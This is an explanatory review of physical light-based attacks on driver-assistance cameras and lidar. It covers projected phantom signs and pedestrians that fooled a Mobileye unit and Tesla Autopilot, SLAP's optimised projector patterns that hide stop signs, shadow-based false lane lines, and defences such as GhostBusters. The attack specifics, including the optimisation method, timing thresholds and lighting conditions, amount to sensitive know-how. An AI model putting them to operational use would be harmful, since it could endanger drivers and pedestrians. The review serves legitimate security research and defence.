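# Laser, light and projector attacks on driver-assistance perception

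## How a car's sensors turn light into decisions, and what attackers try to change

Driver-assistance systems (ADAS) use sensor data to warn the driver, brake or steer while a human remains responsible. Most of them depend on a camera behind the windscreen. Some cars add lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. Both sensors collect light, so a person who controls some of that light can make the software miss a real object, misread it or react to one that isn't there, without opening the car or breaking into its network. Researchers have done this with projectors, lasers, infrared lamps and flickering LEDs, and in a few experiments with only a mirror or a shadow.

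In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use camera-based sign recognition.

### From a stop sign to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign in daylight, the sign's red paint absorbs most of the green and blue light and reflects some of the rest toward the car. The camera measures the paint's reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it, so a single image offers no general way to tell a red surface under white light from a white surface under red light. Many of the attacks exploit this ambiguity.

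The light passes through the lens and then through an infrared cut-off filter in front of the sensor. This filter blocks near-infrared light (roughly 780 to 1,000 nanometres), which people cannot see but silicon sensors detect, because it would spoil the colours. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, put the cut-off in car cameras at about 700 nanometres, and add that a strong enough infrared source still gets some light through. A mosaic of tiny colour filters sits behind this filter. Each pixel records one colour band, and software fills in the others from the neighbouring pixels.

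Each pixel collects light for a set time, called the exposure. The camera usually sets the exposure based on the brightness of the scene, so one very bright spot can darken everything else. A pixel that fills up before the exposure ends outputs its maximum value and records no detail. A road with low sun and a tunnel mouth has more contrast than one exposure can capture, so many car cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) fusion, which combines several exposures into one image that keeps detail in dark and bright areas. If the exposures are taken at different moments, a light that changes between them causes the camera to combine inconsistent frames.

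Many sensors also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row, so they capture the top and bottom of the stop sign at slightly different moments. This hardly matters under steady light, but when a lamp flickers faster than the eye can follow, some rows record a lit sign and others a dark one, and the image has stripes.

An image processor corrects colour, noise and contrast, then passes the picture to an object detector, a model that finds objects in an image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. The detector initially produces many overlapping boxes around the same sign, so a step called non-maximum suppression drops low-confidence boxes, then deletes any that overlap a box with higher confidence. Some systems use the detector's label to identify the sign, while others run a separate sign classifier on the cropped box. Finding a sign and identifying it are together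 called traffic sign recognition.

One frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links detections over time. It predicts where each known object should appear next and matches new boxes to the predictions. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design in which a new box counts as an object only after the detector finds it in a set number of consecutive frames, and a missing object stays on the list for a while before the tracker deletes it. The planner uses the listed objects' positions and speeds to work out a path, then sends commands to the throttle, steering and brakes. For signs, some cars only show the driver a symbol. Khan and colleagues point out that each stage relies on the output of the one before. The planner treats a wrong label from the detector as correct unless a map or another sensor contradicts it.

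Lidar supplies its own light, sending out infrared laser pulses and timing their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres and hit a surface 30 metres away. Measurements in many directions form a point cloud, which another detector searches for clusters shaped like cars or people. Lidar works well in the dark but less well in heavy rain, fog or snow. Carmakers differ widely in how much they use it. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's robotaxis.

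In a car with several kinds of sensor, sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate of the surroundings. Early fusion merges raw data or intermediate features, so an error in one sensor's data can spread into the shared estimate before anything checks it. Late fusion merges finished detections, which makes it easier to notice when the camera and the lidar disagree.

How much a wrong estimate matters depends on who is driving. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5. A Level 0 system may warn the driver or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both. Levels 0 to 2 count as driver assistance, and the human has to watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives under set conditions and hands control back to the human when those conditions end. A Level 4 system needs no human fallback within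 its area of operation, and a Level 5 system has no such limit on area or conditions. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* describes the danger of corrupted sensor data as false driving reactions, and at Levels 1 and 2 as a fake warning that distracts the driver. This understates the danger at Level 2, where the car steers and brakes until the driver intervenes, and the driver may have only a second or two to notice.

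### Three ways in for outside light

Outside light can enter this chain at three places. It can fall on the scene, as when a projector casts a pattern onto the stop sign, and the camera then accurately records the altered scene. It can enter the lens directly, from a laser or lamp pointed at the car, and add brightness to the image that doesn't correspond to any object on the road. It can also reach the lidar receiver, which may register an outside pulse as an echo of the lidar's own.

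The entry point largely determines which protection could help. For example, an infrared cut-off filter doesn't block visible light on a sign, and better timing checks in a lidar don't protect a camera. The entry point also determines how hard the attack is. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that blinding a camera with an LED requires darkness and a distance of a few metres, because the power needed rises steeply with distance. The paper considers a laser that misleads the software without blinding the camera a more realistic threat. Its evidence for this comes from modelling the laser's effect by adding a bright spot to camera data.

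*Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of attack on lidar, saturation and spoofing. In saturation, a weak light source at the sensor's wavelength creates false points at random positions, while a strong one blinds the sensor to part or all of its view. In spoofing, the attacker times light pulses so that the false points form an object at a chosen position.

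### Five objectives

Nearly all the experiments aim at one of five errors.

| Objective | What goes wrong | Road example | Manoeuvre it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The system misses an object that is there | A projected pattern keeps the detector from finding a stop sign | The car enters the junction without braking |
| Altering | The system finds the object and mislabels it | A 30 km/h sign comes out as 80 | The car speeds up in a residential street |
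| Creating | The system detects an object that is absent | A projector throws a picture of a pedestrian onto the road | The car brakes hard with traffic close behind |
| Blinding | The system loses the image, or part of it | A bright beam washes out a red traffic light | The car fails to stop, or hands back control abruptly |
| Delaying | The system reacts late | Projected clutter slows the software while the car ahead brakes | The car brakes too late and hits it |

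Several of these examples come close to real experiments. Gupta and Passerone recount one in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the model classified it as 80. Other experiments created false objects. *MobilBye* (2019) describes a drone that projected false traffic signs for a commercial Mobileye unit, and *Phantom of the ADAS* reports that phantoms, flat projected or displayed pictures of objects that a system treats as real, triggered braking and steering in a Tesla. Hiding an object and blinding a camera can lead to the same crash, but software can in principle detect blinding because the picture is visibly ruined. After a successful hiding attack, the rest of the image is fine and nothing indicates that an object is missing.

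Delaying is the least obvious of the five, and it works by slowing the clean-up and tracking steps. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so its work grows with the square of the number of boxes, but detectors cap that number, which limits the delay. Tracking is more vulnerable. According to Ma and colleagues, its computation grows with the number of detections times the square of the number of tracked objects. Their projected patterns produce many short-lived false objects that fill the tracker's list, though few appear in the final output. The average delay across several perception systems, scenes and computers was 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres. An earlier attempt with printed patches caused no slowdown.

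In driving simulators, the projected attack caused outcomes such as collisions and ignored stop signs at an average rate of 97 per cent, compared with zero for earlier delaying attacks. However, the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, and nobody drove a real car into the pattern.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* to the original image *x*. In an untargeted attack, any error by the model *f* will do, so *δ* only has to make *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*). In a targeted attack, the model must output a particular wrong label *t*, so that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that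 a human must recognise the object correctly both before and after the change.

Some light attacks are not adversarial examples by that stricter definition. A phantom pedestrian looks like a pedestrian to people too, so the detector correctly identifies what the image shows, even though no pedestrian is on the road. People can't make out a washed-out image either.

Researchers still disagree about why small changes cause models to fail. One well-known explanation is that a model adds up evidence over thousands of pixels, so tiny changes that each favour the wrong answer accumulate. Fang and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which changing every input value by 0.5 raises the probability of the wrong class from 5 to 88 per cent. On a road, such faint changes are often lost in the camera's noise, and distance and viewing angle distort the rest. Physical attackers therefore mostly use changes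 that people can see, and rely on people dismissing them as unimportant.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change will most disrupt its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs, or builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers to the target. Researchers use "grey-box" inconsistently for cases in between. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses it for transfer from another model, while Khan and colleagues use it for partial knowledge of the target. Black-box results are the most relevant to production cars because their software is closed. Attacks transfer unreliably to these cars. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of printed attack, sign and car across four commercial models, and two worked.

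### Success per frame and success per drive

The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the intended error occurs. Papers often count frames, but a driver cares about the whole approach to a junction. A per-frame rate can't be converted into a success rate for whole approaches without knowing what the car does between frames.

Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models tested still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing the spot. With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might otherwise detect the sign, while a creating attack has to succeed only once. If an attack fails in every frame of the first half of the approach and works in every frame of the second half, its success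 rate per frame is 50 per cent, but its success rate per drive is zero for hiding and 100 per cent for creating.

Suppose the approach is divided into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign in memory, and an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *p*. Hiding a sign then succeeds on a whole drive with probability *p*<sup>*m*</sup>, and creating a fake one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With *p* at 50 per cent and five stretches, that gives about 3 per cent for hiding and 97 per cent for creating. Recalculated this way, the success rate of one published white-box hiding attack fell from 56.8 per cent per frame to 6.6 per cent per drive, and that of a stronger one fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent.

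These attacks used printed patches, so the numbers are of little use for judging projectors or lasers, though the same reasoning applies to any attack on a car with this kind of memory. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but real stretches share the same weather, sign and camera, so successes and failures probably cluster. That would make hiding a sign somewhat easier than the formula predicts, and creating a fake one somewhat harder.

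Trackers similarly complicate the count for cars and pedestrians. A tracker that retains a lost object for some frames can bridge a brief hiding attack, but it can also fill the gaps in a flickering false object. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traced sensor errors through to driving behaviour across 121 papers. It rates an attack with a per-frame success rate below 90 per cent as intermittent at best, but allows for tracking to turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

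### How surveys sort the attacks, and where light fits

Surveys classify these attacks in different ways. *Towards robust sensing* sorts them by whether they hide, add or misclassify objects, which matches the first three objectives above. Guesmi and colleagues group 94 physical attacks by the task they target, such as sign recognition or depth estimation. Khan and colleagues classify 48 studies on seven dimensions, including sensor, goal, attacker knowledge and test environment. In 41 of the 48, the attack acts on the sensor's input, before any software has run. Only 15 studies include real-world testing.

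Gupta and Passerone identify three attack surfaces over a vision system's life: the training data, the model itself and the input from its sensors. They conclude that the sensor input is the most exposed in practice. Tampering with training data or model code generally takes privileged access, whereas a patch, a printed sign or a light source works from the roadside. Their conclusion is a sensible judgement about cost and access, but it doesn't rest on a count of real attacks. The 41 of 48 figure isn't such a count either, since it measures what researchers choose to study.

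Fang and colleagues divide physical attacks into invasive and non-invasive, the most important distinction for attacks that use light. Invasive attacks cover part of the object with something opaque, typically a sticker. Non-invasive attacks leave the object alone, and optical attacks are the main example. Fang and colleagues then divide optical attacks into light irradiation and manipulation of the imaging device. This second division is awkward because projectors count as manipulation of the imaging device even when the pattern lands on a road sign. Sorting attacks by where the light enters avoids this problem.

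An attacker has to put a sticker on the sign in advance and leave it there, where rain can damage it, a road crew can remove it and every passing driver can see it. Light needs no contact with the target, as *CAPAA* (2025) notes of projectors, and an attacker can switch it on for one car and then off again. The pattern can also change from frame to frame, as it did in the delaying attack, and Zhang and colleagues describe a projector attack that used short bursts to get past anomaly-detection software. The light leaves no mark on the sign, so unless the car stored its camera images, there might be no evidence of the attack.

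Sunlight can wash out a projected image, and an attacker using light needs a line of sight and powered equipment nearby when the car arrives. A sticker works in daylight and can be left unattended.

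## Projected and displayed objects that are not there

A phantom, such as a projected pedestrian or a stop sign on a screen, takes little skill to make because the attacker doesn't need to compute a special pattern or know anything about the model. Most of the public evidence on commercial equipment comes from one group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, which tested a Mobileye warning unit and then a Tesla Model X.

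### Why a detector accepts a flat picture

Developers train an object detector on road images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around the pedestrians, cars and signs. Training adjusts the model until its boxes and labels agree with the human ones. The model learns which outlines, edges and colours go with the label "pedestrian", and a decent projection reproduces all of these.

Ordinary training sets contain hardly any projections, and none labelled as fake. Training therefore never penalises a model for classifying a projected pedestrian as a pedestrian, so the model does not learn the cues a person would use, such as asphalt showing through the figure's coat. The Ben-Gurion team found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, also detected photographs of people in advertisements as pedestrians.

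A second possible explanation is that a camera image doesn't hold enough information to tell a phantom from a real object. If so, the remedy is another sensor; if the first explanation is right, it is better training data. Ignoring all displayed signs wouldn't work in either case, because many motorways show their speed limits on electronic panels that cars are supposed to obey.

### Speed signs for a Mobileye unit

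*MobilBye* tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that reads road signs and shows them to the driver on a small display. It doesn't brake or steer. The researchers projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove a Renault Captur at about 25 km/h, changing one property of the sign at a time.

The unit did not detect signs less than 16 centimetres across, but it detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. Colour made no difference, and the unit detected even a black-and-white sign. The outline did matter, and when the team put the same speed limit inside seven other shapes, including a triangle, a star and an arrow, the unit detected none of them.

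The researchers also projected 21 speeds that don't appear on real signs. The unit ignored 15 of them. It displayed 5 as 5, 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. These results support a weaker claim than *MobilBye*'s conclusion that such signs mislead the unit. This looks like a classifier that matches signs to a fixed list of speed limits and rejects those that don't resemble any of them closely enough. Such a list offers little protection, because an attacker can project a real speed limit.

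Daylight is a bigger obstacle because a projector can only add light to a surface, so the contrast of its picture depends on how much light is already there. If a projector adds 200 lux to a wall under a street lamp that provides 10 lux, the bright parts of the picture are 21 times as bright as the dark parts. In direct sun, at around 100,000 lux, they are only 0.2 per cent brighter. The team made 20 drives for each hour of the day and had some success at all hours, but did best in the evening and at night. The white screen probably contributed to the daytime successes.

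A sign shown for 100 milliseconds was enough to cause a false reading, but shorter ones failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate. In the drone test, the unit displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a city road with a real limit of 30. An attentive driver would dismiss that number, but the error would matter more in a car that sets its own speed from the signs it detects.

*MobilBye* suggests checking each sign against a shared database, or giving real signs a code that contains their position and a digital signature. Either check could catch a fake speed-limit sign showing 90 in a 30 zone, but according to the paper, false satellite-navigation signals could defeat both.

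### A pedestrian, a lane and a stop sign for a Tesla

In the Tesla tests, the car also acted on what it detected. The Model X ran Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, on two successive generations of onboard computer, HW2.5 and HW3.

On a closed road, the team projected a pedestrian in front of an HW2.5 car with its cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed a pedestrian ahead, and the car braked to 14 mph (23 km/h) on its own. The slowdown was mild, but the test is important because the false detection got through every later stage of the software and triggered the brakes. The test was a demonstration and doesn't give a success rate.

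Another projection showed lane lines that veered toward the other side of the road. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports that the car followed them toward the oncoming lane. The driver then braked and took over.

The team also measured how long a phantom must appear for the car to detect it. They put a screen 2 metres in front of the car, which was presumably parked, and played 24 videos of a projected stop sign at 24 frames per second. The first video showed the sign for one frame in every second, the next for two consecutive frames, and so on up to a full second. The sign appeared at different points within the second so that a chance match with the camera's timing wouldn't decide the result. The car detected every phantom that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

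Relatively few trials support that figure. A longer phantom has fewer possible starting points within a second, so the one-frame video contained 24 appearances, the ten-frame video 15 and the last video only one. If the team played each video once, phantoms longer than ten frames appeared 105 times in total. That is enough to show the effect is reliable on a nearby screen, but the exact threshold is uncertain.

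A car travels about 3.3 metres in 416 milliseconds at 18 mph, and 12 metres at 65 mph. A phantom therefore needs to be visible for only a short part of the approach, and a car that stores signs in memory may keep acting on it after it disappears. However, a moving car might need longer than 416 milliseconds to register a small, distant sign.

In the last demonstration, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) stood a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road in place of a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in the upper left corner for nine consecutive frames, and Autopilot stopped the car in the road.

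Published accounts disagree about how long that sign was visible. The project page for *Phantom of the ADAS* gives 125 milliseconds, while *Demo*, which describes the set-up in more detail, gives 500. The longer figure is almost certainly right for the Tesla. A 2020 Wired article on Ben-Gurion University's website, *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, says that 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) fooled the Mobileye unit, so the figure on the project page seems to be the Mobileye result. Even 500 milliseconds may be a little high, since nine frames last that long only at 18 frames per second. At the more usual 24 to 30, they would last 300 to 375 milliseconds.

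Someone looking straight at the screen can notice a stop sign shown for half a second, so the team wrote an algorithm that finds the parts of a video least likely to attract a viewer's eye. They say the method would adapt easily to a highway billboard. A billboard would be a harder test because it stands beside the road, while the television stood directly in the car's path.

### Why radar did not prevent the braking

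The Model X braked for a projected pedestrian even though it also had forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, which get no echo from a projection. The researchers guess that Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for an obstacle that only the camera detects.

Comparing the expected harms makes this guess plausible. Let *p* be the probability that an object detected only by the camera is real, *M* the harm of failing to brake for a real object, and *F* the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about one in a thousand. Hardly anyone projects pedestrians onto the road in ordinary traffic, so a confident camera detection easily passes that threshold, and braking is sensible unless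 someone is deliberately exploiting the policy.

A missing radar echo is also weak evidence that the road is clear. People reflect radar much less strongly than cars do, and many automotive radars filter out stationary objects because roads are full of signs, bridges and parked vehicles.

Radar could hardly have helped with the other two phantoms. Lane markings are paint, which only the camera detects. The stop sign appeared on a solid television, and radar can't detect what a screen displays.

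Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in the Wired article that lidar would not have been susceptible, because it measures distance and ignores the image on a billboard. That's convincing for the pedestrian, since lidar would measure a flat road, but less so for the stop sign, since a billboard and a real stop sign are both flat, solid boards. To tell them apart, the car would still have to check the board's size and shape, or consult a map.

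Ben Nassi, who led the research, replied that a system that ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents. The researchers hadn't tested a car with lidar, so they had no test results to settle the disagreement.

According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Hardware 4.0 Revealed*, Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y, and later included a high-definition radar in its hardware 4.0 package. Cars without radar can't use it to check what the camera detects.

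### How Mobileye and Tesla responded

The researchers kept both companies informed between May and October 2019, and Threatpost printed the companies' replies as the researchers relayed them. Mobileye denied that there was any flaw, because its system had seen an image of a street sign and "this is good enough". That's fair as a description of sign recognition, but a driver wants to know the speed limit, and for that the sign has to be genuine.

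Tesla declined to comment because some of the work had used an experimental stop-sign feature that required changing the car's internal configuration. The researchers replied that they had left the stop-sign demonstration out of their first paper for this reason and had done nothing to influence the braking or lane-following.

An incident with no attacker also suggests that false stop signs can cause problems outside the laboratory. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a Model 3 on Autopilot that kept braking on the same stretch of road. Its owner traced the problem to a large stop sign printed on a billboard.

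After the billboard experiment, Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over at any time. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people don't use it that way. In *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* (2020), Ars Technica's reporter partly sided with Tesla, saying that the car had mostly responded reasonably and that the lane clip showed exactly what should happen, since the driver noticed the swerve and took control. The same article cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers polled thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on.

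Tesla's argument works better for steering than for braking. An attentive driver can correct a drift toward the wrong lane, given a second or two. When a car brakes hard for a phantom, the braking has already begun by the time the driver notices, and the danger is being hit from behind.

### Later tests of false lanes and flat pictures

Two later studies looked at false lane lines. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected lane lines in front of small research cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. The cars steered well away from their normal path, but the software's frame rate and processing time hardly changed. A monitor that looks for signs of overload would therefore miss this attack, although it might catch attacks that cause delays by flooding a tracker. The cars were an easy target, however, because they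 had one camera and no sensor fusion, and a neural network's estimate of where the road went fed almost directly into the steering.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used sunlight instead of a projector. A slotted canopy cast a shadow on the road with bright strips inside it. Lane-detection software is often designed to remove shadows so that they don't obscure real markings, but this process tends to preserve bright areas within the shadows. The strips were shaped roughly like lane lines, so the software detected them as lane lines.

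In simulation, one false line never caused a crash. The car briefly misjudged the lane, then corrected itself using the real markings or the kerb. Two parallel false lines formed a complete lane, which the car followed. When the researchers repeated the test with a 2022 Honda Civic running openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system, the car steered between the bright strips into cardboard barriers.

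That is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the test lane makes the result hard to generalise. The real markings were 1.6 metres apart, which is narrower than the Civic and less than half the width of a normal American highway lane. The software may have stopped following them more readily than it would the lines on an actual road. Tracking the lanes over time kept the software from accepting between 58.5 and 68 per cent of the false ones. Tracking works best against errors that flicker, so it is less suited to a strip of sunlight, which stays in place.

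Attackers can exploit the same weakness in detectors with printed pictures instead of light. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes hiding road signs in printed advertisements so that neither the printing house nor passing drivers notice them. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, flat pictures distorted to look right from one position. In a driving simulator, in both sunny and cloudy weather, they caused misclassification in every frame when the car was 7 to 8 metres away, a distance that leaves it little room to do anything except brake hard.

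Public evidence on newer production cars is limited, and the best-known test involves missing a real obstacle rather than detecting a false one. In 2025, a Tesla owner drove toward a wall painted to look like open road. Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* reports that a Model Y with the older HW3 computer failed the test. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software braked in time without help, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the painted wall test while FSD v12 fails* (2025).

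The result suggests that Tesla's newer systems are better at recognising a flat surface, but the vehicle, computer and software all changed at once, so it's unclear which of them helped. It also doesn't show that the Cybertruck would ignore a projected pedestrian. A correct estimate of depth would help with both braking for the wall and ignoring a phantom, but a system could also pass the wall test by braking whenever its estimate is uncertain, which would make it more likely to brake for phantoms.

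### GhostBusters: checking a sign with four networks

The Ben-Gurion team's own answer was GhostBusters, which they presented in *Phantom of the ADAS*. It uses only the camera. After the object detector finds a sign, four small neural networks each examine a different property of it:

- **Light:** The first network receives the brightness of each pixel in the sign. A projected sign is usually brighter than a painted one at night, and the car's own headlights can wash out parts of it.
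- **Surface:** The second receives the sign in full colour. Bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- **Context:** The third receives the area around the sign with the sign itself blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- **Depth:** The fourth receives the motion of each part of the image between frames. As the car moves, a sign on a post shifts against the background, while a sign projected onto a wall moves with the wall.

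A fifth network, the combiner, classifies the sign as real or fake. It takes the four networks' internal activations as input because these carry more detail than their final answers. The four networks' answers differed on 90 per cent of the images, but the combiner could still produce the right answer.

The team filmed real signs from a car at night, then drove past signs that they had projected onto nine surfaces. These collections provided 20,432 training images and 5,108 test images. The team also trained the context network on 20,658 images of places where a sign would or wouldn't make sense.

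GhostBusters detected 99.4 per cent of the phantoms in the test without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained on the same images of real and projected signs detected 97.6 per cent, so splitting the task cut the share of missed phantoms by three-quarters. The phantoms' success rate against seven existing sign detectors ranged from 81.2 to 99.7 per cent. It fell to an average of less than 1 per cent when the team added GhostBusters.

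Even the single network did well, so video from an ordinary camera contains enough information to distinguish most projected signs from real ones. The detectors accepted phantoms largely because nobody had trained them to use that information.

The team also attacked GhostBusters with eight white-box methods. The combined system was more accurate than the individual networks by over 50 per cent on average, partly because passing one of the four checks can make another harder to pass. For instance, projecting a stop sign onto a smooth wall hides the surface texture, but a wall is an odd place for a stop sign. The attacker also can't control some properties, since a projector can change the colours on a wall but can't make part of the wall move separately from the rest.

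GhostBusters has only been shown to work on a narrow set of cases. The training images came from night-time driving, and all the phantoms were projected road signs. There were no phantom pedestrians, lane lines or signs on digital billboards, even though the team's most striking demonstration used a billboard. The reported speed of 1.2 milliseconds per sign was measured on a desktop graphics card that wasn't also running the rest of a car's software. Two more phantom detectors, PhaDe and DeGhost, appeared in 2024.

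The zero false-positive rate should also be interpreted cautiously, because the team chose the decision threshold to produce it. If about half the test images showed real signs, an underlying error rate of one in 850 could easily have gone unnoticed. That rate would be a serious problem on the road, where phantoms are extremely rare. The researchers knew of no real attack when they published the first Tesla results. If one sign in a million were a phantom, a filter that wrongly rejected 0.1 per cent of real signs would discard about 1,000 of them, including some stop signs, for every phantom it caught.

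If the car ignored every sign that failed the filter's check, an attacker could try to make a real stop sign look like a projection so that the car would ignore it. A carmaker could reduce this risk by using the filter only to soften the car's reaction, for example by warning the driver instead of braking hard.

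## Projected patterns that hide real signs and vehicles

A projector can also hide a real object. The attacker shines a computed pattern onto a stop sign, and the object detector no longer finds the sign. Phantoms require no knowledge of the model, but hiding patterns usually do, because the attacker has to calculate which colours, in which places, will most reduce the detector's confidence. The attacker then has to reproduce those colours on a surface that already has its own colour.

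The most detailed measurements come from *SLAP* ("short-lived adversarial perturbations"), a 2021 paper by Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oxford. They projected patterns onto a real stop sign and counted how often four models missed it.

### What light can do to a painted sign

In each colour channel, the camera records roughly *r*(*A* + *P*), where *r* is the share of light that the paint reflects, *A* is the ambient light and *P* is the light from the projector. As with phantoms, the projector can only add light, so it can't make any part of the sign reflect less light.

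The sign's paint also limits the colours a projector can produce on it. Red paint reflects little green or blue light, so projecting those colours onto it changes little. The white letters reflect red, green and blue light, so they can take on many tints. In the SLAP measurements, the red areas stayed in shades of red, while the white areas could turn much bluer. A printed sticker can be black or white anywhere on the sign, which gives its designer far more choice.

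How much the attacker can change the sign depends on the ratio (*A* + *P*)/*A*, where *A* is the ambient light and *P* is the light the projector adds. A 2,000-lumen projector that spreads its light over one square metre adds 2,000 lux. In an office with 500 lux of ambient light, this raises the total to 2,500 lux, or 5 times the ambient level. Outdoors at 18,000 lux, a figure the SLAP paper gives for a sunny day, the total is only about 1.1 times the ambient level.

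SLAP uses measurements to learn which colours a projector can produce on a sign. The team projected a range of colours onto the sign, recorded the results and trained a small neural network to predict the camera's colour from the surface colour and the projected colour. Its error was less than 1 per cent per channel on the colours used to train it. The network models the combined effect of projector, paint, ambient light and camera, so a large change in any of them makes its predictions less reliable.

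### Computing a pattern for the whole approach

The colour network is differentiable, so the researchers can calculate how a small change in the projected colour affects the recorded colour. They connect the network to the detector to calculate how each part of the projected image affects the detector's confidence score for the stop sign. They then adjust the image repeatedly to lower that score.

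A pattern tuned to a single photograph would probably fail once the car had moved a few metres. SLAP therefore uses a method called Expectation over Transformation, which optimises the pattern over many simulated scenes. Each scene places the sign on a post beside a road and varies its size, viewing angle, tilt and brightness. In simplified form, the optimisation looks for the projected image *w* that minimises

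E[*J*(*f*(*t* + *m*·*𝒫*(*x*, *w*)))] + *λ*‖*𝒫*(*x*, *w*) − *x*‖ + TV(*w*).

Here *x* is the unaltered sign and *𝒫*(*x*, *w*) is the colour network's prediction of how it will look under the projection. The function *m* fits the sign into a road scene *t*, *f* is the model under attack, and *J* measures the model's confidence in the stop sign. E is the average over the random scenes. The second term, weighted by *λ*, penalises large changes to the sign. The last term, total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring parts of the pattern, which the camera would tend to blur. The pattern is made of coarse blocks because fine detail disappears at a distance.

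### Success falls as the surroundings get brighter

Two of the four models, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, are object detectors that search the whole image. The other two, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN, are sign classifiers that receive a cropped image of the sign. The team filmed the sign indoors from 1 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 30 degrees to either side.

The projector added at most about 800 lux of white light, which gives the multiplication factors in the second column. The other columns show the attack success rate, which is the share of frames in which a model missed the sign when the pattern was computed for that model.

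| Ambient light | Illumination multiplied by up to | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 5.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 2.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

Ambient light at sunset is about 400 lux on a clear day and about 40 lux under cloud, so an attack with a projector of this strength is mainly a threat around dawn and dusk, on very dark days and at night. The team expected full-beam headlights to weaken the attack but didn't test this.

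Mask R-CNN resisted the projected patterns best. It sometimes recognised the sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a pattern confined to the sign can't change. But it took 300 milliseconds per frame, compared with 22 for YOLOv3. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so switching to the more robust model would slow the car's reactions.

The team also tried the attack on a private road shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux. A car with its headlights on approached the sign at 10 to 15 km/h. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77 per cent of frames. The patterns had been computed indoors for the same light level, and they still worked at the new location.

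The road test covered distances from 18 metres to about 7, where the sign left the frame. The footage came from a phone, and no driving software acted on the result. Against a car that stores the signs it detects, 77 per cent may not be enough. If that were the chance of hiding the sign throughout each of five independent stretches of the approach, the attack would succeed on only 27 per cent of drives.

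### Patterns for models the attacker doesn't know

These are white-box results. When Lovisotto and colleagues tried each pattern on the other models, its success depended heavily on the light. At 120 lux, the pattern for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7 per cent of frames, and the pattern for YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4 per cent. At 300 lux, those rates fell to 32 and 3.6 per cent. Neither detector's pattern ever fooled Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux.

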